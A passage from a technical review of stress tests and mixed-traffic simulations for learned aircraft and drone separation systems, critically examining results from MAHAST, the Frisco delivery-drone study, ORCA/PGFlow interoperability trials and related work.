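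The reward also omits the probability term that made the original method a search for the most likely failure. It therefore doesn't penalise an adversary for implausible behaviour, such as braking and accelerating every 12 seconds for half an hour. The A320's speed range and the fixed routes prevent physically impossible behaviour, but the failures are not ranked by likelihood. Guo and colleagues say the failures can be treated as worst cases. That is reasonable if "worst" refers to the amount of disruption, but a regulator cannot use the results to tell a pilot's ordinary lapse from a manoeuvre that nobody would fly.

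All the adversaries share one network, so testers can add an adversary by copying the network to another aircraft. During training, the simulator reassigns the roles at random in each test. Earlier studies often fixed the roles, for instance by always putting the tested aircraft in front, and an adversary trained that way may learn maneuvers that work only from behind.

### One, two and five adversaries

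Guo and colleagues ran 200 episodes for each number of adversaries. For comparison, they replaced the trained adversaries with aircraft that chose among the three actions at random.

| Adversaries | Adversary and tested aircraft | Two tested aircraft | Two adversaries | All failed aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.84 / 1.03 | 0.18 / 0.17 | 0 / 0 | 2.02 / 1.20 |
| 2 | 3.52 / 1.88 | 0.34 / 0.21 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 3.89 / 2.12 |
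| 5 | 4.97 / 4.53 | 0.17 / 0.27 | 0.16 / 0.40 | 5.30 / 5.20 |

*Failed aircraft per episode, by who was involved. The first figure is for trained adversaries, the second for random actions.*

At two failed aircraft per loss, the single trained adversary lost separation from a tested aircraft in about 92% of episodes, and the random one in about 52%. Guo and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but with 200 episodes a difference of 40 percentage points is too large to be chance, so training clearly produced a more dangerous aircraft. The random adversary's result is at least as notable, because it had no strategy and still lost separation from a tested aircraft in about half the episodes.

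With five adversaries, the advantage of training nearly disappears. The totals of 5.30 and 5.20 correspond to about 530 and 520 losses over 200 episodes, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The five-adversary result therefore does not support Guo and colleagues' claim that the trained adversaries consistently beat the random ones.

The study reports no results without adversaries, so the effect of adding the first one is unknown. This matters most for losses between two tested aircraft. With one adversary in the sector, there were 17 or 18 of these in 200 episodes, whether the adversary was trained or random. The adversary may have caused them by disturbing the traffic, or they may have happened anyway. Brittain and Wei's 2019 results, in which losses were extremely rare, cannot serve as a baseline because those tests used Boeing 747s and different sectors.

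### Losses that no speed advice could prevent

An aircraft in these tables may fail even if the software made no mistake. Suppose an adversary and a tested aircraft approach the crossing on different routes, from the same distance and at the same speed. The adversary copies the tested aircraft's actions with a 12-second delay. If the tested aircraft speeds up, it builds a small lead for 12 seconds, until the adversary speeds up too. If it then slows down, it loses that lead.

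However often the aircraft changes speed, it can get ahead or fall behind by at most the distance that the full speed difference covers in 12 seconds. At 346 − 156 = 190 knots, that is about 0.6 nautical miles. (These limits are indicated speeds, and true speeds at cruising altitude are higher, so the real distance could be around 1 mile.) The two aircraft therefore reach the crossing almost together, and any policy would fail in the same way, however good it was.

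Two adversaries on one route can also trap a tested aircraft between them if the one in front flies at the minimum speed and the one behind at the maximum. A controller would turn one of the aircraft or change its altitude, but this system can do neither.

Testers could separate the two kinds of failure by replaying each episode with a planner that is given the adversary's moves in advance. If the planner finds a sequence of speeds that keeps all aircraft at least 3 nautical miles apart, the loss was avoidable and the policy is at fault. If it finds none, the system needs another kind of manoeuvre, or a rule that keeps such aircraft out of the sector. Guo and colleagues did not run a check like this, so how the 92% divides between the two kinds is unknown.

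The MAHAST paper also does not describe any individual failure, whereas Lee and colleagues did so for ACAS X. Its abstract claims that the method detects "diverse failures", but the results sort the losses of separation only by which aircraft were involved. A designer who wanted to repair the policy would have to go back to the recorded flights.

### Aircraft that hold their speed

In the second experiment, some aircraft lose communication and cannot receive information about the traffic around them. Guo and colleagues assume that such an aircraft would sensibly keep its speed constant. In their 2023 simulations, Brittain and colleagues distinguish between aircraft that lose communication, and so cannot observe intruders, and aircraft that lack separation software. The speed-holding aircraft in the MAHAST tests behave more like those without the software.

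Guo and colleagues describe only a failure to receive, so the tested aircraft can presumably still detect the aircraft that hold their speed. These should be the easiest kind of non-cooperative traffic to handle, because they are detectable and never change speed.

| Adversaries | Speed-holders | Adversary and tested | Speed-holder and tested | Two tested | No tested aircraft involved | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
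| 1 | 1 | 1.74 / 1.05 | 0.97 / 1.04 | 0.12 / 0.18 | 0.07 / 0.04 | 2.90 / 2.31 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.65 / 0.89 | 1.64 / 1.76 | 0.27 / 0.11 | 0.17 / 0.13 | 3.73 / 2.89 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.50 / 0.92 | 3.90 / 3.91 | 0.23 / 0.24 | 0.45 / 0.35 | 6.08 / 5.42 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.11 / 0.71 | 5.48 / 5.38 | 0.14 / 0.07 | 1.36 / 1.12 | 8.09 / 7.28 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.88 / 2.04 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.17 / 0.19 | 0.11 / 0.07 | 3.14 / 3.26 |
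| 2 | 2 | 3.24 / 1.67 | 2.01 / 1.77 | 0.42 / 0.19 | 0.36 / 0.18 | 6.03 / 3.81 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.85 / 1.56 | 3.41 / 3.81 | 0.24 / 0.15 | 0.86 / 0.60 | 7.36 / 6.12 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.94 / 1.09 | 5.30 / 4.89 | 0.14 / 0.13 | 2.20 / 1.49 | 9.58 / 7.60 |
| 5 | 1 | 7.41 / 3.94 | 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.27 / 0.19 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 9.11 / 5.56 |
| 5 | 2 | 7.39 / 4.00 | 1.75 / 1.57 | 0.47 / 0.20 | 0.97 / 0.67 | 10.58 / 6.44 |
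| 5 | 5 | 5.12 / 3.48 | 3.07 / 3.09 | 0.25 / 0.19 | 1.79 / 1.40 | 10.23 / 8.16 |
| 5 | 10 | 4.81 / 2.42 | 3.83 / 4.02 | 0.24 / 0.09 | 4.24 / 2.74 | 13.12 / 9.27 |

*Failed aircraft per episode over 200 episodes, trained adversaries first and random actions second. The column for losses without a tested aircraft adds up three columns of the original.*

The last column overstates the system's failures. In the row with the highest total, 4.24 of the 13.12 failed aircraft had losses in which no aircraft was running the tested software.

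With one adversary and ten speed-holders in the sector, encounters between the adversary and tested aircraft produced 1.11 failed aircraft per episode, and encounters with speed-holders produced 5.48. Speed-holders therefore caused most of these failures, but each one caused only 0.55 on average, about half the adversary's figure. The adversary's figure is also low because it used some of its flights against speed-holders. Counting all its victims, the figure is 1.80, and it lies between 1.80 and 1.84 in every setting with a single trained adversary. The adversary brought about a loss in roughly nine episodes out of ten, regardless of which other aircraft were in the sector.

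A lone non-cooperative aircraft that held its speed lost separation from a tested aircraft in about half the episodes, about as often as one that chose its speed at random. Its predictable speed does not seem to have helped the software.

Dividing the losses by the number of aircraft pairs that could have had them makes the comparison fairer. With one adversary and ten speed-holders, 19 aircraft run the tested system, so each episode contains 190 pairs of a speed-holder and a tested aircraft, 171 pairs of tested aircraft, and 45 pairs of speed-holders.

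| Pair | Losses per 1,000 pairs, trained adversary | Losses per 1,000 pairs, random adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Two tested aircraft | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Two speed-holders | 7.4 | 8.2 |
| Speed-holder and tested aircraft | 14.4 | 14.2 |
| Adversary and tested aircraft | 29 | 19 |
| Adversary and speed-holder | 35 | 19 |

*Calculated from the results of Guo and colleagues for one adversary and ten speed-holders, at two failed aircraft per loss. Most pairs never come near each other.*

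In the episodes with the trained adversary, two aircraft running the tested system were about 18 times less likely to lose separation from each other than two aircraft that held their speed. But a tested aircraft was about twice as likely to lose separation from an aircraft holding its speed as another speed-holder was, with a ratio between 1.7 and 2 in all six results with ten speed-holders. The tested system did no better than holding speed against an aircraft flying at random, and its small advantage against the trained adversary could be due to chance.

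The doubling does not prove that the software makes things worse. Two aircraft holding the same speed on the same route never get closer, which makes pairs of speed-holders look safer, and the calculation assumes that the simulator placed the speed-holders at random among the 30 aircraft. Still, the figures show no sign that the software protected any aircraft from a neighbour that did not respond.

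These results also fit the expectation that a shared policy learns to rely on the other aircraft to do its half of the manoeuvre. Lack of control is a less likely explanation here than with an adversary that copies every move. A tested aircraft at 250 knots can speed up or slow down by more than 90 knots, and a 90-knot difference is enough to gain or lose 3 nautical miles in two minutes. Unless another aircraft is in the way, a policy that noticed the steady neighbour early enough should usually be able to pass in front of or behind it.

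### Knock-on losses between tested aircraft

Guo and colleagues also report that, in almost all cases, trained adversaries caused more losses between two aircraft running the tested system than random adversaries did. They suggest that the trained adversaries had learned to work together to push tested aircraft into unsafe manoeuvres.

The individual comparisons are weak, since many involve fewer than 20 losses on each side, and random aircraft caused more losses than trained adversaries in three of the twelve settings with speed-holders. The totals are more convincing. Over the 2,400 episodes with each type of adversary, losses between tested aircraft totaled about 296 with trained adversaries and 193 with random ones. With trained adversaries, the number rose from 76 with one adversary to 97 with two and 123 with five, while with random aircraft it stayed between 60 and 67.

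The knock-on effect appears to be real. A tested aircraft that brakes for an adversary can end up too close to the aircraft behind it, and a test that checks only the adversary's own encounters would miss this. Whether the adversaries cooperate is less certain. Five aircraft that each act alone could also cause more disruption than one, and the experiment without any speed-holders gave the opposite result, with five adversaries causing 17 losses and random actions causing 27.

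Guo and colleagues also observe that adding speed-holders did not clearly increase the number of losses of separation between tested aircraft, and infer that the system still keeps its own aircraft apart to some degree. The low rate for pairs of tested aircraft supports this inference. But every speed-holder replaces a tested aircraft, which leaves fewer tested aircraft that could lose separation from each other. With one trained adversary, the count went from 0.12 to 0.14 while the number of tested aircraft fell by about a third, from 28 to 19, so the rate per tested aircraft increased.

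### When the search itself fails

With five adversaries and no speed-holders in the sector, the trained adversaries caused 4.97 failed aircraft in encounters with the tested system, only slightly more than the 4.53 caused by random actions. When a single tested aircraft became a speed-holder, the figure for trained adversaries rose to 7.41, while the random figure fell to 3.94. It is hard to see how one speed-holder among 30 aircraft could make five adversaries so much more effective.

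The results were similar with two adversaries. They scored 3.52 with no speed-holding aircraft, 1.88 with one (slightly worse than random), and 3.24 with two.

The most likely explanation is that the adversaries' training went badly in those two settings. Reinforcement learning often gives noticeably different results when repeated from a different random start, and Guo and colleagues do not report how many times they trained the adversaries or whether each setting had its own network. If training did go badly, the near-tie between 5.30 and 5.20 reflects a weak adversary, and the tested system copes less well with five adversaries than that result suggests.

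The neighbouring settings show that the system coped less well with an intelligent opponent than with a random one. A tester who had seen only the weak result for two adversaries might have concluded that it coped about equally well with both. Anyone using such a search as evidence of safety would reduce the risk of this error by training the adversary several times and reporting the most successful one.

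### Letting an optimiser choose the speed limits

In the second MAHAST search, all 30 aircraft run the tested system and none are adversaries. The search changes a setting before each test to find the value that causes the most failures. Guo and colleagues first varied the minimum speed between 156 and 280 knots.

Running the simulator is slow, so the search uses Bayesian optimisation, which tries to learn as much as possible from each test. It treats the number of failures as an unknown function f of the setting x, and describes its uncertainty about that function with a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over functions in which nearby settings tend to give similar results. A function K says how similar two settings are. After tests at the settings X with results f, the prediction for a new setting x is a normal distribution with

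mean μ(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ f

variance σ²(x) = K(x, x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ K(X, x)

The mean is a weighted sum of the earlier results, with the most weight on tests at settings similar to x. The variance is K(x, x) before any tests and shrinks as x gets closer to settings already tested. The search then tests the setting with the highest upper confidence bound, μ(x) + kσ(x), where k is a constant the tester chooses.

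Suppose one test at a minimum speed of 160 knots gave 0.2 failed aircraft, and another at 220 knots gave 1.0. Let K(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / 1800) measure the similarity between settings a and b, so that settings 30 knots apart are fairly similar and settings 100 knots apart are almost unrelated. The search can choose among four settings for its next test.

| Minimum speed | Predicted failures μ | Uncertainty σ | μ + 1σ | μ + 3σ |
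|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 knots | 0.64 | 0.59 | 1.23 | 2.42 |
| 230 knots | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.26 | 1.90 |
| 250 knots | 0.60 | 0.79 | 1.39 | 2.98 |
| 280 knots | 0.13 | 0.99 | 1.12 | 3.11 |

*Invented figures.*

With k = 0, the search would choose 230 knots, right next to its best result so far. With k = 1, it chooses 250, where the prediction is lower but less certain. With k = 3, it chooses 280, where the prediction is very uncertain. A larger k therefore makes the search explore more. In the experiment, the search made large jumps for about the first ten tests and smaller ones afterwards, and it found worse settings in both phases.

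Guo and colleagues then let the search vary the maximum speed as well, between 300 and 346 knots. They compared each search with one that picked settings at random.

| Setting varied | Worst result found by the optimiser | Worst result found by random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum speed | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Minimum and maximum speed | 5.40 | 2.60 |
| Minimum speed and number of adversaries | 7.00 | 4.80 |

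*Failed aircraft per episode. The last row belongs to the combined search, in which trained adversaries also fly.*

When the optimiser controlled both speed limits, it caused 5.40 failed aircraft per episode with no adversaries, about as many as five trained adversaries had caused at the normal limits. This result has at least two possible causes. The policy may have responded badly to speeds it had not trained with, or there may have been too little room to manoeuvre for any policy to do better.

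At the normal limits, one aircraft can fly 190 knots faster than another and open a gap of 3 nautical miles in about a minute. If speeds are limited to between 280 and 300 knots, the difference is at most 20 knots, and the same gap takes at least nine minutes. Separating the two causes would again require a planner that searches for any workable sequence of speeds. Guo and colleagues also do not report which limits gave the worst results. A designer would want to know that, and would probably be even more interested in where failures begin, because that point could become an operating limit.

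### How many episodes lie behind each setting

Guo and colleagues ran 200 episodes per setting for the adversary results, but do not say how many they ran for the searches over settings. All six results in the table above are multiples of 0.2, as averages over five episodes would be, or averages over ten if failures were counted in pairs. Six averages over 200 episodes would rarely all be multiples of 0.2.

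If the number was that small, the worst results are probably exaggerated. Suppose 30 settings are equally safe, each with a true average of one failed aircraft per episode, or one loss every two episodes. If a tester runs ten episodes for each, the unluckiest setting will typically have about ten losses by chance, instead of the expected five. The tester would then report a worst setting with 2.0 failed aircraft per episode, twice the true value.

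Differences such as 1.60 against 1.00 are therefore hard to interpret, especially because Guo and colleagues report only one result for each search. The 5.40 is large enough that luck is unlikely to account for most of it. Running a few hundred new episodes at the worst setting would have shown, with little computation, how much was due to luck.

### Adversaries and speed limits together

The third search combines the other two. Before each test, the upper-confidence rule picks a minimum speed and the number of adversaries (one, two or five), and a network trained by proximal policy optimisation then flies the adversaries. The search is meant to find failures that need both a difficult setting and adversarial flying, which separate searches would miss.

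The worst result was 7.00 failed aircraft per episode, against 4.80 when both the settings and the adversaries' actions were random. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the combined search works. But 4.80 is a weak baseline, because five random aircraft at the normal speed limits had already averaged 5.20 in the first experiment. The random search presumably fell short of that because it covered few settings.

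A better comparison for the 7.00 is the average of 5.30 for five trained adversaries at normal speeds, or the 7 to 8 failed aircraft that five better-trained adversaries caused when one or two speed-holders were present. These figures give little reason to think that a high minimum speed and hostile aircraft are worse together than one would expect from each alone. Testing this would take four sets of episodes, covering adversaries alone, the raised minimum speed alone, both, and neither. Guo and colleagues also note that the combined search got stuck several times at settings that were only locally the worst.

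### Related searches in drone traffic

Yang, Egorov and colleagues (2020) had already used an optimiser to choose test conditions in *Stress Testing of UAS Traffic Management Decision Making Systems*. They tested unmanned traffic management (UTM), the automated services meant to coordinate delivery drones and air taxis. According to Guo and colleagues, this search identified the environment settings that led to the most failures, and revising those settings made the system safer. Guo and colleagues suggest using the failures MAHAST finds to improve the tested system, but they did not retrain it and test it again.

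Egorov, Evans and colleagues (2021), two of whom also worked on the 2020 study, say in *Evaluation of UTM Strategic Deconfliction Through End-to-End Simulation* that this kind of search checks whether the algorithms are correct, but not whether the requirements they satisfy are good ones. Their own study examined how large a drone's reserved blocks of airspace need to be. It used a scheduling method from the 2020 work that delays the drone's departure until its blocks no longer overlap with anyone else's.

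The recommended margin for keeping a drone inside its block 95% of the time is about 41 m if it navigates without error, and about 146 m with the largest simulated navigation errors. A scheduler could work flawlessly with 50 m margins and still send poorly navigating drones into each other's airspace. Similarly, the search in MAHAST uses a 3-mile threshold without testing whether that distance is sufficient.

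Guo's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Trustworthy Deep Reinforcement Learning for Aircraft Separation Assurance* (2023), also includes MAHAST, along with a module intended to make a trained policy safer in unfamiliar conditions and a method for explaining the policy's decisions to users. The dissertation treats validation, safer behaviour and explanation as three separate problems.

*Revealing Safety-Critical Scenarios for UTM via Transformer* (Tang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a transformer to test a centralised drone traffic system. The system corrects many faults by itself, so its records consist almost entirely of safe flights. At each step, the adversary picks a drone to disturb rather than flying an aircraft itself. It also picks the disturbance, such as an obstacle in the drone's path or a degraded network connection.

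The researchers train a transformer on recordings of earlier stress tests. They label each step in a recording with the total reward that followed, which is higher for riskier outcomes, and the transformer learns to predict the disturbance from the system's state and that total. To search for failures, they give it the current state and a high total, and it outputs a disturbance of the kind that preceded risky outcomes in the recordings.

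A second component rejects proposed disturbances that are impossible in the current situation. It also rebalances the choice of drones and disturbances according to experts' preferences, which should help keep the search from finding the same failure repeatedly. Tang and colleagues report that, over 700 hours of simulation, their method found vulnerabilities eight times as efficiently as expert-guided testing and found some that traditional methods had missed.

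The eightfold gain, like the success rates in the ACAS X searches, is not a failure rate. The screening partly addresses the plausibility problem in MAHAST by removing events that could not happen, but it does not estimate how probable the remaining events are. A disturbance can pass the screen and still be so rare that no operator would ever see it.

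## Experiments in mixed traffic: other operators' software, human pilots and unresponsive intruders

Most aircraft that a learned separation system will meet in service run another company's software, are flown by a person, or follow a flight plan and ignore other traffic. They are not trying to cause a loss of separation. Several research groups have simulated such traffic without a trained adversary.

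### Two delivery companies over Frisco

Sharifi and colleagues simulated two delivery companies that each have a private network and fly ten drones over Frisco, a suburb of Dallas. Each company has two fixed routes about 10.3 km long. Each route joins one of the other company's routes at a merging point, and the two merged streams then cross at an intersection. The drones can change only their speed, but unlike airliners they can slow to a stop.

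All the drones broadcast their position and speed. In the tests with unequal aircraft, company A's drones fly at up to 45 m/s and detect others up to 1,000 m away, while company B's fly at up to 30 m/s and detect others up to 750 m away. In the tests with equal aircraft, both companies' drones have company A's speed and detection range. A company can use a hand-written set of rules instead of a network. Training ran five times from different random starts, followed by 300 evaluation episodes. An NMAC here means two drones coming within 100 m of each other, after which the simulator removes both.

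| Software of A and B | Aircraft | Same company | Different companies | At merging points | At the intersection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and rules | unequal | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Learned and learned | unequal | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Learned and rules | unequal | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Rules and rules | equal | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
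| Learned and learned | equal | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Learned and rules | equal | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |

*NMACs per episode, by who was involved and by place. Because of rounding, the parts do not always add up to the total.*

With unequal aircraft, two learned fleets had 71% fewer NMACs than two rule-based fleets. Most of the improvement was between drones of the same company, where NMACs fell from 0.50 to 0.05 per episode. NMACs between companies fell only from 0.25 to 0.15. With equal aircraft, NMACs fell from 0.23 to 0.04 within companies but only from 0.30 to 0.26 between them. The routes and the number of drones were the same throughout, so the layout does not explain the contrast. The networks became very good at separating drones that ran the same network, but they were much worse at separating them from the other company's drones, even after 2,500 training episodes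 in the same airspace.

The learned fleets also flew more slowly. With equal aircraft, a delivery took about 7.5 minutes when both companies used networks and about 5 minutes when both used rules. Sharifi and colleagues describe the learned pair as more efficient, but they measure efficiency by the reward, which also includes safety and smooth flying. Longer flights may explain some of the gain in safety.

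The paper's text and results table are inconsistent about where the remaining NMACs happened when two learned fleets flew unequal aircraft. According to the text, most happened at the merging points because many drones never reach the intersection. In the table, all 0.22 NMACs per episode happened at the intersection. The text's explanation is also wrong, because NMACs at that rate remove fewer than one drone in 40. The text's description fits the equal aircraft, where every NMAC between learned fleets happened at a merging point. About three quarters of the NMACs with unequal aircraft, and nearly nine tenths with equal aircraft, involved one drone from each company.

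### How much the smallest figure can support

The most striking result is 0.006 NMACs per episode, for a learned fleet of strong drones flying with a rule-based fleet of weaker ones. Over 300 episodes that is about two events, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.024 per episode. The breakdown also contains entries of 0.001, which would be a third of an event in 300 episodes, so the figures may pool 300 episodes from each of the five training runs. In that case, the total would be nine events in 1,500 episodes.

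Either way, this mixed pairing was safer than two learned fleets, which had 0.22 NMACs per episode. The 37-fold advantage does not hold in general, however. With equal aircraft it shrinks to about a factor of two, 0.14 against 0.30. Those two figures are doubtful, because if each NMAC removes two drones, 0.30 per episode should leave at most 19.4 of the 20 to finish their deliveries, but the paper reports 19.79. The counts of finished deliveries still give the mixed pairing an advantage of about two to one. The figures for unequal aircraft are consistent with each other.

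Sharifi and colleagues take the result as a sign that learned policies can adapt to a rule-based partner. One reason may be that the rules stay fixed throughout training, whereas a partner network would keep changing as it learned. The delivery times fit this account. With equal aircraft, the learned drones took 5.46 minutes and the rule-based drones took 5.02, almost exactly as long as rule-based drones took when flying only with each other, so the learned fleet did most of the waiting.

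Another possible reason is that the two programs use different information. To keep the problem simple, the networks receive data only on aircraft that will reach the next merging point or intersection before the drone itself. A learned drone therefore brakes for aircraft ahead but has no information about one catching up from behind. The rules also consider the nearest following aircraft, so when the two kinds fly together, some drones take account of traffic both ahead and behind.

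A network that detects only the traffic ahead depends on every follower to slow down. If the follower is non-cooperative, such as a drone whose software has failed, the learned drone in front cannot speed up to get away because it has not detected the follower.

### Partners that trained together and partners that did not

All these tests paired the learned policy with the same partner it had trained with. The results therefore do not directly show how the policy would perform alongside a new company's software or an existing company's updated software.

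The conventions that develop in training can be arbitrary. Suppose that in one training run, company A's drones learn to speed up and company B's learn to slow down whenever two drones would reach the merging point together. In another run, the roles are reversed. If a tester combines A's network from the first run with B's network from the second, both drones speed up and arrive together, even though each network would pass any test with its own partner.

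The five training runs could have been used to check for this without further training. Combining A's network from each run with B's network from each of the other four gives 20 pairs that had not trained together. If those pairs had about as many NMACs as the original ones, that would be good evidence that the policies don't depend on private conventions. Sharifi and colleagues do not report such a test.

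The nearest available evidence comes from two programs that involve no learning. In *Evaluating Interoperability of Deconfliction Algorithms in UAS Traffic Management*, Bilgin, Verdoucq and colleagues (2025) put drones with different avoidance methods into the same small circle of airspace, on routes that mostly pass near the centre. Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA) calculates the smallest change in two drones' relative velocity that will keep them apart, then makes half of that change and leaves the other half to the other drone. Potential Guidance Flow (PGFlow) treats drones as obstacles in a moving fluid. It pushes each drone away from the others and always turns it to the right.

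ORCA and PGFlow could clash. If two drones need to change their relative velocity by 4 metres per second, an ORCA drone changes its own by 2. If the other drone does nothing, the ORCA drone is still 2 short at the next step, makes half of that change, and so on, while the distance shrinks. The drones can also turn in conflicting directions. Two drones that meet head-on move apart if both turn right, but if the smallest change for the ORCA drone is a left turn and the PGFlow drone turns right, they both move towards the same side.

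Bilgin and her co-authors ran 1,000 trials for each combination and calculated risk ratios from the NMAC rates with and without the software. They set the NMAC threshold at 15 m.

| Drones in the circle | All ORCA | All PGFlow | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

*Risk ratios. Lower is safer.*

Mixed ORCA and PGFlow traffic did worse than either method alone at every traffic level. If mixing had no effect of its own, the mixture's risk ratio should fall between the other two. With four drones, the mixture had about 0.16 NMACs per trial, compared with 0.09 for ORCA and 0.10 for PGFlow. Over 1,000 trials, that gap is too large to attribute to chance.

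The table also understates the risk between two drones that use different methods, because its result for the mixture includes pairs that use the same method. With two drones of each kind, four of the six pairs are mixed. If all pairs are equally likely to meet, and same-method pairs do as well as they did without the other method present, the mixed pairs must have a risk ratio of about 0.26, roughly twice the value for either method alone.

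In the abstract, Bilgin and colleagues call the performance of the mixture "comparable" and conclude that operating different tools together is feasible. They are more cautious in the discussion, where they mention limits to interoperability and suggest that the cause may be a lack of coordination between methods that do not communicate intent. Both descriptions have some basis. The mixture still removed about 80% of the NMACs, but a regulator who had approved each program on its own results would have expected about half as many NMACs among the four drones as actually occurred.

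This looks like the opposite of what happened over Frisco, where a mixed pair of fleets did best. The most likely explanation is the difference in training. One of the Frisco fleets had thousands of episodes to adjust to the other, whereas nobody had adapted ORCA and PGFlow to each other. The two experiments also used different manoeuvres and routes, so they can't confirm this. But they do suggest that results with a familiar partner are a poor guide to results with an unfamiliar one.

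### Intruders with fixed and changing intent

An aircraft's intent is where it will go, not its current position and speed. An intruder has fixed intent if it keeps to one plan throughout the encounter, even if it does nothing to avoid other aircraft, and changing intent if it may turn or pick a new destination partway through.

Some learned systems take intent as an input. The network that Brittain and colleagues trained for air taxis in New York receives each intruder's next five waypoints and its last action. The unequipped air taxis in the tests followed their flight plans, so the waypoints were presumably correct. If such an aircraft left its plan, the network would receive five wrong waypoints, which may be worse than receiving none. The Frisco drones receive no waypoints for other aircraft and have to infer intent from speed, heading, acceleration and distance.

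If an intruder flies straight at 30 metres per second, a prediction from its current course stays accurate. If it starts to turn by 3 degrees per second just after the prediction, the predicted position is about 80 m wrong after 10 seconds, 300 m wrong after 20, and 660 m wrong after 30. Watching the intruder for longer before the turn would not reduce these errors. With an NMAC threshold of 100 m, the prediction is of little use after about the first 10 seconds.

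In *Resilient multi-agent reinforcement learning for centralised tactical conflict resolution*, Fremond, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction with a ground-based service that resolves conflicts for drones and air taxis. The service uses one transformer network for all the aircraft it directs. When non-cooperative aircraft are present, it can direct only part of the traffic.

One version of the network was trained under ideal conditions and others with imperfect information, including errors in reported positions, loss of communication and defective sensors. The most resilient version, trained with several kinds of fault together, had about a third as many critical safety violations in non-cooperative traffic as the version trained under ideal conditions.

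Training with bad data may help against aircraft that do not respond because a network given unreliable traffic data learns to leave more room. An aircraft that has lost communication may also fail to react to its neighbours during training, which would give the network some practice with unresponsive traffic. The tests combined poor data with non-cooperative aircraft, so it is unclear how much of the threefold reduction in violations came from better handling of each. The reduction is also relative, and could mean a fall from 30 violations in 100 flights to 10 or from 3 in a million to 1.

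The resilient version remained robust when cooperative aircraft shared the airspace with non-cooperative ones whose intent was fixed. It showed what Fremond and colleagues call a "modest vulnerability" when all the intruders were non-cooperative and their intent changed. Changing intent is a plausible cause, but the second condition also had no cooperative intruders. Testing changing intent in the half-cooperative traffic and fixed intent in the fully non-cooperative traffic would separate the two effects.

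The robustness against fixed intent is encouraging because, in the stress tests with speed-holding airliners, an intruder that never changed speed was about as dangerous as one that acted at random. The network in those tests had trained only with aircraft that ran its own policy. A steady intruder seems easy to avoid only if something in training led the network to detect that it was steady.

### Look-ahead time

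Look-ahead time is how far into the future a system searches for conflicts. Bilgin and colleagues describe two tools that air traffic controllers already use. Medium-term conflict detection can warn a planning controller up to 18 minutes ahead, and short-term conflict alert warns within minutes of a predicted loss of separation. Drone systems often have much less time, because drones fly short routes at low altitude and detect each other at short range.

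Fremond and colleagues also simulated drones together with airliners and light aircraft. They conclude that bringing drones into today's airspace classes, which determine which aircraft controllers must keep apart, remains hazardous for a ground-based service if the look-ahead is short and there is too little time to react. A better policy cannot remove this hazard entirely, because past a certain point the drone cannot get out of the way whatever the network decides.

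The two drone models in the Frisco study provide an example. Suppose a drone that can only brake is flying at 20 metres per second, on a collision course with a light aircraft crossing its path at right angles at 60 metres per second (about 117 knots).

| Drone | Detects the aircraft at | Time to collision | Miss distance if it brakes at once | Miss distance after a 5-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
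| Weaker model | 750 m | 12 s | about 70 m | about 25 m |
| Stronger model | 1,000 m | 16 s | about 200 m | about 100 m |

*Calculated from the braking rates and detection ranges in the Frisco study. The encounter is invented.*

The weaker drone cannot reach a miss distance of 100 m even with a perfect policy and no delay. Some delay is unavoidable, because a ground service needs time to receive the aircraft's position, compute an instruction and transmit it. The last 5 seconds of warning add more distance than any earlier 5 seconds, because the distance a braking drone gains grows with the square of the time.

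A longer look-ahead gives the drone more time to act, but it only helps if the prediction stays correct. A minute's warning is far better than ten seconds when the intruder keeps to its plan, but if its pilot may turn at any moment, much of what the software predicts for that minute will be wrong. The software can keep the drone clear of everywhere the intruder might go, which takes up a lot of airspace, or it can wait for better information and risk acting too late. The combination of fixed intent and ample look-ahead makes the problem easy, so a test that provides both does not show how a system performs without them.

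### A drone among aircraft flown by visual rules

Many light aircraft fly under visual flight rules (VFR), so their pilots avoid other traffic mainly by looking out of the window. In much of the lower airspace, no controller keeps these aircraft apart. Their pilots can change course without telling anyone. A small drone is hard for them to see, so the drone has to do most of the collision avoidance.

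*Reinforcement Learning for UAV Adaptive Conflict Detection and Resolution with VFR-dominated Aircraft* (2026), a conference paper from Dresden, describes a drone that used proximal policy optimisation to learn to avoid crewed aircraft. The simulation models the drone in detail, including its orientation, so the drone must tilt before it can accelerate sideways. The crewed aircraft is modelled as a point moving in three dimensions at realistic speeds, with some randomness in its motion to represent the pilot's decisions. The drone receives the aircraft's position and heading, a risk warning and a record of recent avoidance manoeuvres. The reward heavily penalises breaches of separation and time spent in a risk zone.

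After training, the drone flew collision-free paths and responded to sudden intrusions without reprogramming. The paper concludes that the method "reliably clears collisions" and that operations in low-altitude airspace could be automated. The strength of a collision-free record as evidence for this depends on the number of flights. If there were no collisions in 100 flights, that would still be compatible with a true collision rate of about 3%. Avoiding collisions is also a much lower standard than keeping the required distance.

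The random pilot is a reasonable first model, and it is demanding in one respect, since the drone cannot rely on any help. But real pilots follow roads and coastlines, fly standard circuits around airfields, and turn right when they meet another aircraft head-on. A network that learned these habits could do better than one that trained with random motion. A real pilot who notices the drone at the last moment may also swerve to the same side as the drone, because both are reacting to the same danger. Random motion rarely produces this failure. To produce it regularly, a simulation needs a pilot whose actions depend on what the drone does.

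### What "non-cooperative" meant in each experiment

| Study | The other aircraft | Do they try to avoid a conflict? | What the test mainly varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharifi and colleagues | another company's drones | yes | whether the partner runs the same policy |
| Bilgin and colleagues | drones with another avoidance method | yes | whether the two methods fit together |
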